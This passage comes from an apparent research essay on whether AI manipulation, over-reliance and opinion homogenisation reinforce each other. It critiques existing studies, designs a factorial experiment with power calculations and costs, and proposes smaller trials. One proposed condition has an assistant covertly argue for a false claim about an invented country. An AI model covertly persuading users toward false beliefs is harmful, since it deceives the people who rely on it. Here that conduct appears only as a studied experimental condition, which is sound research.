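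Even a reliable kink would not show that the loop had closed. A new version may answer differently, refuse different questions or attract different uses, and any of these could change what people write about. The analysis assumes that each version learned from recent human data, but it does not compare that version with an otherwise identical one that did not.

The measure also mostly records what people discuss, not what they believe. In a worked example that the researchers gave the model, a user asks whether any government has studied "reality shifting", and the model lists "reality shifting" and "government" as concepts. It would list the same concepts whether the user believed in the practice or thought it absurd. Two people arguing for and against abortion would also raise many of the same concepts, so public opinion could split without changing the measure.

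Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence. They acknowledge that other events at the time could have affected the results and that they do not know why diversity dropped.

Neither the simulation nor the WildChat analysis varied manipulation. The simulated authority had no aim of its own, and nobody recorded whether the chatbots in WildChat were trying to persuade their users. At most, the two studies provide evidence about a loop between reliance and homogenisation. Velez and colleagues included a manipulator in their field experiment, but they did not train a later model on what the participants went on to write.

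AI companies could run much stronger tests. A company could give a new version of its chatbot to a random half of its users a month before the rest, which would separate the effects of the version from other changes over time. It could also train two versions that differ only in whether they learn from recent or older conversations. Researchers outside the companies have fewer options, but Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen participants.

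### The missing experiment

Testing whether manipulation, over-reliance and homogenisation amplify one another would require an experiment that varies all three. Imagine groups of 20 people who spend several weeks answering factual questions about an invented country. The researchers assign each group at random to one of eight conditions, which combine three choices:

- The assistant either argues covertly for a false claim or has no such aim.
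- Participants either see the assistant's answer immediately, which encourages reliance, or must first record their own answer and a reason for it.
- Everyone in the group uses the same assistant, or the members divide among four assistants that tend to make different mistakes.

Because the country is invented, nobody would leave with false beliefs about the real world, and the researchers would know every right answer. They would also know how accurate each assistant was, so they could tell reliance from over-reliance. They would measure the accuracy of the group's average answer, then end the manipulation, publish a correction and measure how much of the error remained some weeks later.

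The main result would be the three-way interaction, which is the interaction between manipulation and reliance in groups that share one assistant minus the same interaction in groups that use several. In the earlier example, when the weight on the AI rises from 0 to 0.5, the interaction between manipulation and reliance is 6.25 if the manipulator controls the only AI and 0.39 if the manipulator controls one of four. The three-way interaction would therefore be 6.25 − 0.39 = 5.86.

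The researchers would have to decide how many of the four assistants the manipulator controls. If he controls only one, variety protects the group partly by exposing fewer people. To test whether variety also helps people notice the manipulation, they would need to compare groups in which the same number of people had been exposed.

### Why it would need so many people

The number of groups needed depends on the smallest effect the experiment should be able to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the true effect must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate.

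Start with the effect of a single factor, such as manipulation. If half of N groups are in each condition and results are measured in standard deviations, each half's average has a variance of 2/N. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 4/N, so

0.2 = 2.8 × √(4 / N)

N = 4 × 2.8² / 0.2² = 784

The three-way interaction is harder to detect because it adds and subtracts the averages of eight conditions, each with only N/8 groups. Each average has a variance of 8/N, and all eight together have a variance of 64/N. This gives

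N = 64 × 2.8² / 0.2² = 12,544

This is 16 times as many groups. With 20 people in each, the experiment needs about 250,000 people. The group has to be the unit because its members influence one another and a group has only one average answer, however many members it has.

| Effect of 0.2 standard deviations | Units needed | People, in groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 784 | 15,680 |
| Interaction of two factors | 3,136 | 62,720 |
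| Interaction of three factors | 12,544 | 250,880 |
| Interaction of four factors | 50,176 | 1,003,520 |

The three-way experiment would need 250,880 people, more than three times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues' large study of political persuasion, in which most participants took part in only one session. If each person took part for ten hours, at the $10 an hour that Chuang and colleagues paid, wages alone would come to about $25 million.

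The number needed could be higher still, because researchers can encourage reliance but not impose it. If the encouragement produced only half the intended difference in reliance, the measured interaction might also be halved, and detecting it would take four times as many groups. The eight conditions also test only whether the effects interact, not whether they contribute to a feedback loop. To test for a loop, researchers would have to give some groups an assistant that learned from their own writing and others one that stayed fixed. This adds a fourth factor, and detecting an interaction among all four would take about a million people.

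Two changes would make the experiment smaller. Testing every group beforehand would account for some of the differences between groups that have nothing to do with the experiment. If the earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.7, this would cut the number of groups needed by about half. Looking only for large effects would also greatly reduce the number. Detecting a three-way interaction of 0.5 standard deviations would take about 2,000 groups, or 40,000 people. But if the experiment then found no effect, there could still be a smaller interaction that matters across a whole society.

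Simulated participants cost far less than human ones. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) reports a factorial experiment with seven language models and 100 questions, which combined five levels of detail about the simulated people with three forms of interaction. Different forms of interaction produced largely different opinions, so the design of a simulation partly determines how varied its population looks. Simulations could help researchers choose the most promising conditions to test, but the gap between models and people in *DEBATE* is a reason not to rely on them to estimate the size of an effect.

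### What smaller trials could establish

Two-factor trials could answer parts of the question with far fewer participants. The trial of reliance and persuasion described earlier measures individual beliefs, so it can treat each person as a unit. By the same formula, it would need 3,136 people, not groups, to detect an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations. It could establish whether heavy users are easier to mislead, but not whether a group would correct their mistakes.

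A second trial could vary manipulation and whether people share an assistant, without varying reliance. This does require groups, but they could be smaller. Detecting an interaction of 0.5 standard deviations would take about 500 groups of four, or 2,000 people, which is fewer than took part in *DEBATE*. The researchers could record whether anyone noticed the manipulation and whether the others listened. But four people may be too few to include a natural dissenter, so if a group missed the manipulation, a larger community might still notice it.

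Researchers could test the loop by varying both the manipulation and whether the assistant learns from the group. To make it learn, they could give it the group's latest written answers as source material between rounds, which would imitate retraining without the expense. They would slant the assistant's answers in the first round only, then track the resulting error through later rounds. If the error faded quickly with a fixed assistant but persisted with one that learned from the group, the loop would be sustaining it.

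Such a trial would probably exaggerate the loop's strength, because 20 people would supply everything the assistant learned, whereas any 20 real users contribute almost nothing to a commercial model's training. Researchers could partly correct for this by mixing the group's answers with varying amounts of independent text. They could then estimate how much the group must influence the assistant for an error to persist after the manipulation that caused it has ended.
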